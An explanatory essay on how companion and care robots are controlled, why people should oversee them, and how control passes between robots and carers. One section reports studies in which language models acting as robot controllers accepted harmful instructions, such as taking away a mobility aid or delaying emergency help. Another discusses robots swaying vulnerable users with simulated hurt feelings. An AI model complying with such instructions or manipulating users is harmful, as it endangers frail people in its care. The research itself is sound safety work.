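# Human control of companion and care robots, and how work is divided between people and machines

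## What are companion and care robots, and how are they controlled today?

Companion and care robots are machines that keep people company or help look after them. Most of their users are old, ill or disabled, and some are children. Some robots look like soft toys, some sit on a table and talk, and a few roll or walk around the home. People control all of them in some way. Engineers decide what the robot can do, a relative or nurse sets its timetable, and for certain tasks a worker in another city steers its arms.

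### Kinds of robot

Researchers have no agreed definition of a robot. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, the usual definition is an embodied machine that uses sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators (motors and other moving parts) to respond, in order to perform a specified task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition, and a smartphone fits some common versions of it, which helps explain why many researchers prefer not to define the word.

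A *social robot* is a physical machine that acts at least partly on its own and communicates with people in order to serve them. It doesn't have to speak or look human, but it must have a body, so chatbots don't count. This excludes the AI personas that a social enterprise in south-west England offers to older people who live alone. Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University describe that scheme in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026).

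A *companion robot* is a social robot whose main purpose is company, conversation or comfort. The best-known example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds when people interact with it. ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop device that talks, is another, though it also shows that the category has no sharp boundary. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older people for a study of ElliQ as an aid to managing their health at home. In the study, the device offers reminders and wellness check-ins as well as company.

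A robot that does those extra jobs is a *care robot*. It helps to look after a person through physical help, monitoring, reminders or social contact. Stretch, from the Californian company Hello Robot, is a slim machine on wheels with a telescoping gripper. Home humanoids are harder to classify, because the label depends on the use as much as on the hardware. NEO, from the company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. It is sold for housework, but becomes a care robot when somebody uses it to look after a person.

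The *care recipient* is the person the robot helps look after. A *carer* is a human who gives care, paid or unpaid. The *deployer* is the person or organization, such as a care home, that puts the robot to use with other people.

### Why there is demand

Interest in these machines comes largely from a shortage of people to do the work. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, a June 2026 Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, attributes the deepening US shortage of home care aides to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), from the University of New Hampshire (UNH), reports that demand for in-home carers already exceeds supply. Families told the university's researchers that round-the-clock care costs nearly $6,000 a month for help at home and more than $100,000 a year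 for long-term care.

Relatives fill much of the gap. Downs, in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a student poster from the same university, cites more than 7 million American adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and 15 million unpaid carers who give them 18 billion hours a year. That works out at about 23 hours a week per carer. For all elder care, GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back* cites a figure of 38.2 million unpaid carers from a 2025 Bureau of Labor Statistics report. The number of people aged 65 and over in the United States is also expected to grow, from 54.1 million in 2019 to more than 80 million by 2040, according to Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) in *Assist-As-Needed*.

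These figures measure need and unpaid work, not vacant care jobs. They also don't show how many of those 18 billion hours go to tasks a robot could take over.

### Four ways to control a robot

*Human control* is people's ability to determine what a robot does, through its design, its settings or intervention while it runs. *Human oversight* is the part of control that involves watching a running system and stepping in to reduce risk. In practice, control takes roughly four forms, which a single task can illustrate. Suppose a woman with early dementia is supposed to take a pill at eight every evening. The bottle is in her kitchen, and her son lives an hour away.

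With control through *design and settings*, people make their decisions beforehand. Engineers choose which reminders the robot can give and what it does if she ignores them; her son enters the time and perhaps the wording. At eight o'clock no human does anything. The choices can be quite fine-grained. Gangaraju and colleagues programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet screen on its chest, to give graded help with medication. It starts with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if that fails, and finally drives to the place where the pills are and talks the person through each step. Whoever writes the rule for moving from one level to the next has decided how much she does for herself. (The team tried the system in a laboratory with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, and had yet to test it with people who have dementia.)

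*Teleoperation* means a person steers the robot from a distance. At eight, an operator views the kitchen through the robot's cameras, drives it over to her, delivers the reminder and watches whether she swallows the tablet. Some earlier research robots for dementia care worked this way. Gangaraju and colleagues describe one that gave people help according to need, but only because a human operator made the decisions. Teleoperation keeps a person in charge of every judgement, but it takes up the operator's evening and may let a stranger see into the home.

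Under *supervised autonomy*, the robot proposes or starts an action, and a person can approve, correct or stop it. The robot begins the reminder by itself while her son follows on his phone. If he knows that she took the tablet early, he cancels it; if she seems confused, he rings her. UNH (2021) announced a similar plan for its own care robot. A sensor near the pill bottle would detect that nobody had moved the bottle, and the robot would give a spoken reminder. After a few failed attempts, it would alert a carer elsewhere, who could step in. The carer therefore gets involved only after the robot has failed, and depends entirely on the sensor. If a woman picks up the bottle, forgets what she was doing and puts it down again, the sensor would register that the bottle had moved, so under the announced design the carer might well not be alerted.

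The loosest form of human control is *autonomy with a stop command*. The robot gives the reminder, repeats it and decides when to give up. A person can only end the episode, with a spoken "stop", a button or the power switch. This protects the user from unwanted, repeated reminders. It does less for her health, because a stop command can end a wrong action but can't start the right one, so the tablet is still in the bottle after she has stopped the robot.

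Real robots combine these forms of control. Design shapes what every robot does, and most robots also have settings. The same robot may do one chore on its own and the next while a person steers it remotely, so control is more accurately described for each task than for the robot as a whole.

### A robot in Durham, New Hampshire

The household in the Associated Press story is an example of this mixture. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him. The couple could not find enough home care. After their second service dog died, Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at UNH, to ask about robotic dogs. The couple got a Stretch 4 instead, which they call Robbie.

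Robbie spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom and rolls out several times. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, yes or no, and plays a workout video on its screen if he agrees. This is a small example of supervised autonomy, with Brian as the supervisor. Robbie also prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine, and takes him through an evening routine. A prompt to wash comes on only after he has entered the bathroom. The whole protocol hangs on the wall of the flat, so anyone there can check what the robot will do.

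The robot reminds him to do things he would otherwise forget. He told the reporter that he had realised he could not remember to wash his face, and that the prompts "just really kind of set me free almost." Brenda still provides the care that prompts cannot. She has hours less work each day, and she now leaves him with Robbie while she buys groceries. She used to have them delivered because she was afraid to be away too long.

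Some retellings credit the robot with doing more. GOOD reports that Robbie fetches water bottles from the fridge. The Los Angeles Times reports only that a typical Stretch 4 has a gripper that can retrieve a bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw. Newsday ran the same story with a photograph of a robot bringing somebody a drink in a demonstration at the university. According to the caption, an engineer is operating the robot.

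The story calls Robbie a robot "piloted by" the university, which appears to mean that the university is trying it out, not driving it. Sajay Arthanat, a professor of occupational therapy on the project, told Sanborn that the team puts "fully autonomous robots" into the homes of people with dementia. From outside, the researchers tailor the software to each household, and graduate students maintain the prototype. Sanborn describes five pilot families, each taking part for about six months. One participant initially liked the idea of a daily reminder to put on proper shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he knew he could manage without it. This called for a conversation and a change of settings, not remote driving, and the laboratory currently handles most settings changes. Downs lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support among the project's limitations.

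UNH (2026) stated in September that the system runs on its own, needs no daily maintenance and "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts. The university gave no figures to support this. The last claim is surely too strong, because a machine that speaks and plays videos can repeat a prompt or alert someone else, but it cannot make a person comply.

### What the machines can and cannot do in late 2026

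Monitoring and prompting are the most mature parts of the technology. Galvez Trigo and Willis point out on Robohub that systems that detect a fall and alert someone else are much further along than anything that could lift the fallen person off the floor. The screen avatars, voice speakers and robotic cats and dogs now in use cannot help someone up, wash them or dress them. Software used to identify emotions from faces performs worst on older faces, which is a problem for products meant for older people.

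A robot's prompts can respond to what a person is doing. When motion sensors in one of the New Hampshire homes detected that the care recipient had stood at the microwave for longer than a set number of seconds, the system treated this as a sign of confusion. The robot then drove over and showed a video, made for that household, on how to use the microwave. Robots can also lead structured activities. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), a robot delivered cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental exercises, by itself for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia. Relatives often helped start the sessions, so the robot was more autonomous in running them than in setting them up.

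Home humanoids are meant to do physical chores, but people still do much of the controlling. One such robot, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025, it completed no task on its own, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even with the operator's help, NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher, the Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

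1X has kept working on NEO in the year since that test. Its chief executive has promised that NEO will do most tasks by itself before the end of 2026, though not very well at first. The company describes the product more modestly, saying that first owners get a robot that does basic jobs alone, with cooking blocked. For other tasks, the owner books a session in "Expert Mode" and then gives a 1X employee access by voice or phone. The employee, who works in the United States, sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a headset, while rings of light at the sides of its head change colour to show that a human is in control. Owners can also steer NEO remotely themselves. 1X gets training data from each session and presents remote operation as a step towards autonomy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the rule of thumb that a task of more than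 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone.

Supply is uncertain too. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its California factory had begun full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year, and that it planned to ship the first ones to customers in 2026. At the time, the robots it was making were going to its own laboratory and internal home tests. 1X introduced new hands with a sense of touch in July, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that reliable autonomy for everyday chores was still missing. Tesla is further behind and now aims to deliver its humanoid, Optimus, to customers in late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, names hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

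A humanoid robot can also injure a frail person by falling on them, and remote control adds another possible cause of falls. A Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator had apparently disconnected. Stretch, which costs nearly $30,000, avoids much of this risk because it has wheels and a modest shape.

### Control and company

Arguments about care robots often confuse whether a human controls the robot with whether the care recipient still has human company. These can differ. When a man's NEO is in Expert Mode, a trained person watches and directs its every movement, but that operator is there to do a chore such as loading the dishwasher, and the man may not have had a visitor all week.

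A robot that works without a human operator can also prompt people to spend time together. One such robot in the New Hampshire pilots was set up to remind a man to go for a walk with his wife whenever the temperature rose above 65°F (about 18°C).

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Nyholm reports a long-standing worry that care robots will reduce the contact with other humans that helps older people relieve stress and prevent cognitive decline. Better stop buttons and more attentive operators would not restore that contact, and frequent visitors would not fix a reminder set for the wrong hour unless one of them could correct it.

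Galvez Trigo and Willis explain on Robohub that loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships are insufficient, and that a person can feel it in a crowded care home. They doubt that a robot can cure loneliness by being in the room, and think it more useful to ask whether the robot helps someone keep up with the people who matter to them. The English scheme with AI personas tries to take this into account by running alongside a charity's volunteer visitor service, which has a waiting list.

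In Durham, the division of work can change within an afternoon while control of the robot stays the same. Brenda Marquis can go out to play mahjong with her friends because, as she put it, "Robbie's gonna take care of him." Her husband stays with the robot, which runs under the same settings as it did that morning.

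## Why should a person stay in control of a companion or care robot?

When Brenda Marquis goes out, nobody steers the robot that stays with her husband. Whether that matters depends on why a person should be in control. There are four main arguments for human control: somebody has to answer for any harm, robots can sway impressionable people, robots misjudge the people they serve, and those people have a right to run their own lives. The arguments support different kinds of control, so a relative who wants "a human in charge" may need a live operator, a better settings menu, or only a company that pays for any harm.

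### Somebody has to answer for harm

Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take her evening tablet, then loses its record that she has taken it. It repeats the reminder, and she takes a second tablet. Someone then owes the family an explanation and perhaps compensation, and someone has to stop it happening again. The robot can't do any of this. It has machine autonomy, meaning it can follow a complex program without human input at the time, but as Formosa (2021) notes in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, machines are not moral agents, at least for now. If people can fairly answer only for what they had the power to affect, then anyone who answers for the robot must be able to direct it.

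That conclusion requires only that someone be able to direct the robot, not that anyone was directing it at eight o'clock. The manufacturer decided how the robot stores its records and what it does when one is missing. The woman's son decided that she could safely be alone with it. Both had power over the outcome without having to watch the robot. People already treat other machines this way. Lifts once had attendants, and now the manufacturer and the building's owner are responsible for a lift that runs without one.

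Responsibility can rest with makers and deployers if they accept it, but often they don't. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, cite research by Widder and Nafus in which developers of the underlying AI models tend to regard fairness as the application developers' job, while application developers tend to regard it as the model developers' job. A care robot may combine one company's model with another company's hardware and a relative's settings, so each can blame another. The remedy is to name in advance who is responsible for which failure, and to keep records that show which failure occurred. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, a survey of the field, reports the view of Winfield and colleagues that accountability depends on this kind of transparency.

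Adding a supervisor can even make responsibility harder to assign. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that bringing people into a robot's decisions raises new accountability problems, because the system and an identifiable individual then shape the result together. A remote worker who watches a dozen robots and can stop them could easily be blamed for a flaw in the software. The responsibility argument is a good reason to have liability rules and keep logs, but it gives little support to live supervision.

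### Robots can sway people who are easily swayed

The second argument is about the robot's influence on its user. Lonely, confused and very young people are easier to persuade than most, and some become attached to a machine quickly. A robot with a body and a friendly manner may persuade them more than a screen would. Others, such as the company that sells the robot or the care home that runs it, set its aims, which may differ from the user's. If so, the user's own judgment isn't enough to protect her. Somebody on her side must be able to find out what the robot is urging her to do and change it.

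Evidence is mixed on whether having a body makes a robot more persuasive. Andriella and colleagues report a review of 65 studies in which people generally perceived a physically present robot more favourably than a virtual one. In healthcare, people followed a robot's instructions better than a tablet's. Other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and an on-screen version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. But in one of these studies, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, and in another, they were more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker after it had failed. Both results suggest that short laboratory tests could understate the influence of a robot someone lives with for months.

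A robot that influences its user's behavior can serve the user's aims or someone else's. Torras gives the example of a man on a diet who sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals. The same programming could raise a company's profits or help a political party. Torras also quotes Oliver's claim that companies design technology to be addictive because they would not make money otherwise. Oliver's claim was about technology in general, with phones as the example, and it doesn't show that any care robot works this way. But a company selling companionship by subscription would have the same incentive.

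A good reply to this is that influence is a normal part of care. Nurses coax people to eat, and Brian Marquis finds his robot's prompts liberating. A ban on influence would rule out most of what these machines do well. Formosa draws a more useful distinction, based on Thaler and Sunstein's work on nudging, between nudges that prompt people to think and nudges that bypass their thinking. A robot prompts thought when it reminds a woman that she wanted to ring her sister on Sundays, but bypasses it when it whimpers as she reaches for the off switch. Formosa finds the second kind more worrying. The distinction is harder to apply in dementia, because the person may be losing the capacity to stop and reflect.

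The dispute over deception is about how far a robot may acceptably influence a person. Torras reports agreement that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be clear that a robot is a machine. People disagree about deception that is meant kindly. Some think it may be acceptable if it benefits the person and doesn't betray her trust. They argue that human carers sometimes feign affection for a patient's sake, so perhaps a robot may too. Against this, Torras cites Turkle's warning that the robot's emotion is simulated but the feelings it evokes are real and may be strong. Telling users the truth doesn't solve the problem, because even those who know they are talking to a machine tend to respond as though it had some kind of consciousness.

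The permissive view depends mostly on the condition about trust. Using a show of affection to comfort someone is different from using it to sell her an upgrade. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she would feel betrayed, so someone else has to judge for her.

Writers also disagree about emotional attachment to robots. In Torras's survey, Levy regards falling in love with robots as completely normal, and Vallverdú and Casacuberta welcome emotional bonds with machines in healthcare. Sullins would limit how designers simulate emotion. Bryson takes the strictest position, that artificial companions should just be servants that people can switch off whenever they like.

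Bryson's view has the advantage of putting the owner in charge, so nobody has to weigh a robot's supposed wishes against the owner's. But it leaves open who the owner is. In a care home, the owner is probably the home, and a resident may have no say over when the robot is switched off. A user who has grown attached to the robot may never want to switch it off. An off switch protects people who can still see a reason to use it, so Sullins's limits on simulated emotion would do more to protect those who can't.

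Live supervision is a poor answer to the influence argument because influence builds up over weeks, and each exchange can look harmless on its own. An operator employed by the manufacturer also works for the company that chose the robot's aims. Instructions that a relative can read, like the protocol on the Marquises' wall, would help more, as would regular reviews by someone with nothing to gain and design rules against sales pitches and displays of hurt feelings. Much of this has to happen before a robot reaches the home. Pearson and Borenstein, whose work on children Torras cites, examine how features such as a gendered appearance or humanlike behaviour may affect a child's development, so that designers can choose better ones.

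### Robots misjudge people

A robot that adapts to someone must first judge whether she is upset, confused or asking for something dangerous. If the robot often gets this wrong and she is badly placed to correct it, another person should be able to. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, observes that in elder care an older adult is more likely to be the subject of an emotion-reading system than to operate it, and so is less able to notice a misreading, question it or opt out.

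#### Reading faces

Galvez Trigo and Willis cite a review for the finding that such software does worst on older faces. That review appears to be *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025), which covers 31 studies from the previous decade. The finding rests mainly on one study it describes, in which Kim and colleagues ran four commercial systems on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. All four did best on the young faces and worst on the old. When a system labelled an older face angry or neutral, the label was also less likely to be right.

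The review includes a contrary result from Zhu and colleagues, who tested one commercial program on 80 computer-generated faces and compared its answers with those of 496 people recruited online. Agreement was strong for older faces (above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and weak only for children's faces (0.4). This is somewhat reassuring for elder care, but it is a reason for caution with robots that look after children.

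Someone could object that people misread faces too, so what matters is how their error rate compares with the robot's. Fölster, Hess and Werheid (2014), in *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding*, found that most earlier research shows people read posed expressions less accurately on older faces, although results for spontaneous expressions are mixed.

Wang compared how well people and five freely available models recognize facial expressions, using 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults. Human raters chose the intended expression 85% of the time for young faces and 76% for older ones, a drop of 8.6 points before rounding. When models were scored on the same six options, accuracy fell by 11.7 points for those trained on AffectNet, a widely used collection of internet photographs, and by 16.3 points for those trained on RAF-DB, another such collection.

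Despite their bigger loss of accuracy on older faces, the two AffectNet models were still right about 78% of the time, roughly as often as the human raters. If only average accuracy mattered, misreading would be a weak argument for keeping a person in control.

But both models recognised fewer than a third of older people's neutral faces and usually mistook the rest for sad or angry. Human raters were also less accurate on older neutral faces than on young ones, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with about 61 for the models. Most people look neutral for much of the day, so a robot with this software could repeatedly judge an older woman to be distressed when she is quietly watching television.

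The fault may be easy to fix. Wang retrained only the last layer of each model, the part that turns what the model has detected into a label. The age gap was between 11 and 21 points after training on young faces, but about 4 points or less after training on older ones. The study is a single-author preprint from a New York school, and it used posed studio portraits, which differ greatly from faces in a dim living room. *Remembering past emotions* cites earlier research in which a program called OpenFace did poorly at identifying facial movements in real-world recordings compared with trained human coders. The human raters in Wang's comparison were also strangers to the people in the photographs, and a daughter looking at her own mother's face would presumably do better than they did.

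#### Judging instructions

Some developers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to turn ordinary requests into robot actions. Azeem and colleagues tested whether such models would treat people fairly and refuse harmful requests. They used only text, without a physical robot.

The fairness test used GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B. The researchers wrote sentences that put the model in a robot's position, inserted a description such as "blind" or "elderly", and calculated which of several fixed endings the model gave the highest probability. Roboticists use the same method to choose a robot's next action. For the robot's facial expression, GPT-3.5 picked sadness for blind and paralysed people and happiness or surprise for most others. Mistral picked sadness for old people. GPT-3.5 also gave blind and paralysed people a low trust rating as work partners. When choosing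 between a disabled and a non-disabled person to cook dinner, it nearly always chose the non-disabled person, whatever the disability. A real robot would make these mistakes only if such descriptions reached the model, which could happen by design, through conversation, or through software that guesses them from camera images.

In the safety test, Azeem and colleagues told four chatbots available in December 2023 that they were controlling a robot, then asked them to rate a list of tasks, 31 of which were harmful. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, rated ten of the harmful tasks acceptable. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted eight, Gemini accepted three and Copilot accepted one. The only harmful task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. Wording made a large difference; ChatGPT and HuggingChat, for example, both rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an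 instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The researchers ran each set of tasks only once under each of two wordings, so the exact counts mean little, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. A more recent study suggests that the problem persists. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models acting as simulated health attendants. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of them. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among the open-weight models, size and release date were the main factors explaining safety, which fits the reply that machines improve. Models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as tampering with a device or delaying an emergency response, less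 often than openly destructive ones.

A model that behaves well in text may not behave well when it controls a robot. *SayDo* (2026) is a safety test of six models controlling simulated robots, designed to measure a failure that text-based tests miss. According to its impact statement, even a model that scores well may not be safe to deploy on a robot.

#### Who can repair the mistake

Azeem and colleagues did not compare the models with human carers. They deliberately used a one-sided standard that treats a model as unsafe if it fails once, as engineers would treat a critical aircraft part. Probably no large human workforce would meet that standard. The averages in Nakao and Takemoto's study are harder to excuse in this way, because a carer who carried out half of all harmful instructions would soon be dismissed.

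Even if robots come to misread people no more often than carers do, their mistakes will be corrected differently. A carer who thinks a woman looks upset can ask her, find out that she is only tired, and remember it. A colleague who knows her better can also correct the carer. A robot can ask too, but if it gives more weight to her face than to her answer, it will repeat the mistake, and so will every other robot with the same software. Torras quotes Bilbeny's remark that one robot can transmit to another exactly everything it knows, which includes its mistakes. A correction can also reach thousands of homes overnight, if somebody notices the mistake and has the power to correct it. The risk of misreading is therefore still a reason for human control when error rates are equal, but a weaker one. Someone must be able to discover and correct the robot's errors, and how quickly they need to do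 so depends on how much harm the errors do in the meantime.

### The user should be able to refuse

The fourth argument is that the care recipient herself should have control, because an adult is entitled to run her own life and to refuse help. A robot that watches, prompts or touches her without her agreement reduces her control over her own life. She must therefore be able to tell it what to do and refuse its help. Torras goes further and argues that people who want to deal only with humans should have that option.

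Formosa argues that a robot can do more by itself without reducing its user's freedom. In Formosa's example, an elderly woman called Sally can't move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that can make tea gives her a choice she didn't have before. If she had to steer it across the room by remote control, she would have more control over the robot, but she would have to put down her novel to use it. A robot that finds its own way, without spilling the tea or stepping on the cat's tail, gives her more control over how she spends her afternoon.

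This works because Sally doesn't care which way the robot goes round the table. When people hand over choices that do matter to them, Formosa thinks they lose some autonomy, even if they agreed to it and the machine chooses well. One example is a robot that decides by its own standards whether to tell its owner about a phone call. This choice surely matters to a lonely person, because the call may be the only one that day.

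Formosa borrows three terms from Borenstein and Arkin to describe how much control a user has over what a robot does. In an "opt in" design, the robot acts only when asked, for example to give advice on clothes. In an "opt out" design, it acts unless the user objects, for example by calling an ambulance after a suspected fall unless she stops it within ten seconds. In a "no way out" design, she has no control, as with a tracker that reports her location to the manufacturer whether or not she agrees. One robot can use all three, so a user learns very little about what she can refuse from a single consent form at delivery.

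The hardest cases are those in which refusing is dangerous. Sharkey and Sharkey, whom Torras cites, ask whether a robot should stop a child from running into heavy traffic if it can. Few people would say no, but children also have to take some risks to learn what danger is. In dementia care, Torras points out, how much say a patient should have depends partly on her state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time.

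Leaving that assessment to the robot would be risky. Formosa imagines one that refuses to carry out a serious command when it detects very strong emotion in its user's face, voice and breath. It waits until she has had time to calm down, to help her make a choice she would stand by. But if the robot reads faces like the models in Wang's study, it could delay an older woman's command because it mistakes her calm expression for anger.

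The autonomy argument can also conflict with the other three. Those arguments favor giving power to manufacturers, relatives and reviewers, which can reduce the power of the person the robot is for. Formosa counts freedom from excessive oversight as part of autonomy, so a son who watches his mother through the robot's camera all day may be both protecting and limiting her. Galvez Trigo and Willis note that older people's acceptance of companion robots depends partly on whether they feel they remain in control. For everyday prompts, the autonomy argument supports giving the person an easy way to say no and having the robot remember the answer, but it doesn't support having somebody else watch.

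### When somebody has to be watching

Only the misreading argument makes a strong case for live supervision, and only for tasks where an error could cause serious harm that is hard to undo, the robot can't reliably catch the error by itself, and a person has enough time to step in.

An unnecessary reminder to put on proper shoes fails the first condition, and changing the settings will fix it. A humanoid toppling onto a frail man fails the third, because nobody watching could react in time. He needs a lighter machine or one that can't fall over. Suppose instead that a confused man has chest pains and tells his robot not to call anyone until morning. The robot should alert a person at once, because waiting could kill him, there is time to intervene, and delaying an emergency response is one of the instructions that the models in Nakao and Takemoto's study had difficulty refusing.

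This doesn't require somebody to watch him all day. The robot could work alone and bring in a human when it needs one, which would save labour and protect his privacy. Deciding when it needs one is difficult. Calling for help whenever the software is unsure works only if the software's confidence tracks its accuracy. In Wang's tests, the three models trained on RAF-DB were less accurate on older faces, and their confidence scores also matched their accuracy less closely. If that means they were overconfident, which is likely when accuracy falls, a robot using them would ask for help too rarely with the older people it was there to look after. It would be safer to fix the triggers in advance, so that a suspected fall or a request to delay medical help always reaches a person, however confident the software is.

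## What makes human control real, and who should hold it?

A fixed trigger ensures that somebody hears about a problem, but not that they understand the alert, can act on it or are the right person to receive it. If the alert goes to a son who is asleep an hour away, nobody is supervising the robot that night.

Philosophers use the term *meaningful human control* for control that takes more than a human being present. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person "in the loop" may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions that any autonomous system should meet, whether in war or in health care. The term still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*), but these two conditions are a good place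 to start.

### Tracking and tracing

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the machine would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work very well, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and how reliable a system must be depends on its purpose. They suggest that a robot in health care should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

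*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is in control. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and that someone can be blamed afterwards.

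Neither condition settles whose reasons the machine should track. The reasons must be human, but they can be bad. A care home's robot could track the manager's wish to save money and still be under meaningful human control.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person who watches a system while it runs. They treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions.

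She needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it, though not necessarily everything. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose what to do and then do it. Someone who hasn't slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to keep paying attention. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

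According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how the oversight goes. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the situation. They apply to one overseer at a time, whereas tracing can lead back to an engineer who left the company years ago.

### A tablet refused twice

The woman with early dementia in the earlier example, here called Joan, is due to take a tablet at eight in the evening. The robot reminds her at eight and she says no. It tries again at twenty past, and she refuses more firmly. The robot can now insist, wait or tell someone.

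The right choice depends on facts the robot may not have. Skipping one cholesterol tablet usually does little harm, but skipping an epilepsy drug can bring on a seizure. Joan may be refusing because the tablet makes her feel sick, she already took it at six, she doesn't recognise it or she has had enough of being told what to do.

A robot that alerts Joan's son after any two refusals fails the tracking test much as the software that looked for snow did. It responds to the number of refusals, which is only sometimes a sign of trouble. To pass, it would have to act differently depending on the medicine, and do nothing more if Joan had already taken it. It wouldn't have to work this out by itself. A nurse could mark two of Joan's five medicines as urgent, and the robot could then track the nurse's reasons with a very simple rule.

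Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. In Joan's kitchen, a dispenser that releases one dose a day would mean the robot didn't have to judge whether a second tablet was safe.

Tracing can fail here without anyone being careless. The engineer who built the pill bottle's sensor knows that it detects when someone lifts the bottle, not whether they swallow a pill, but assumes families will check. Joan's son accepts that he is responsible for her medicines, but he believes the app when it shows "taken". Someone could fix this in ten minutes by showing him what the sensor misses.

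Suppose the robot does alert him. He has causal power if he can ring Joan or send a neighbour with a key. A button that makes the robot repeat its reminder gives him very little, since she has already refused twice. For epistemic access, he needs the name of the medicine, Joan's own words, the time of her last dose and advice on what to do about a late one. An alert that reads "medication incident" gives him none of this. He lacks self-control, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, if he is asleep or too exhausted to pay attention. His intentions matter too. He may dismiss the alert because he wants a quiet evening, or welcome a long record of refusals because he wants his mother to move into a care home.

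Insisting is the weakest of the robot's three options. The robot can't make Joan swallow the tablet, and a fourth prompt is more likely to wear down a confused woman than to give her a reason to take it. It could ask once why she doesn't want it. If the medicine isn't urgent, the robot should then leave her alone and keep a note for the nurse's next visit. If it is urgent, the robot should alert the person Joan has agreed to, and tell Joan it is doing so. This only works if someone has listed the urgent medicines and recorded that person's name before eight o'clock. Much of the control over Joan's evening therefore lies with people who aren't in the room and who made these decisions weeks earlier.

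### Handing over control

When the robot alerts Joan's son, it passes a decision to him. Roboticists call this *variable autonomy*, meaning that a system's independence can change during use, anywhere from running by itself to full teleoperation. A person may take over the whole robot or just one of its functions.

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) lists the choices designers must make, including which functions can pass between person and machine, who can start the transfer, and when and why it should happen. In some systems only the person can start it. NEO's Expert Mode appears to work this way, because the owner books the session. In others the machine can start it too, which helps when the person hasn't noticed a problem, but only if the machine recognises it.

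Whoever takes over must be competent, available and authorised to make the decision. Joan's neighbour is available but has no right to know about her medicines. Her doctor is competent and authorised, but not at work at twenty past eight. Her son may be all three, or he may be in the cinema with his phone off. Methnani and colleagues warn that designers can't count on a reply. A safe handover therefore needs a second person to contact, a time limit based on how long the medicine can wait, and something harmless for the robot to do in the meantime.

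The person also needs enough information to decide without guessing, but not more than he has time to take in. He should know when control passes back, and the robot should get a clear signal of it. Otherwise the robot may start another reminder while the son is on the phone trying to persuade Joan, or the son and the robot may each leave the task to the other.

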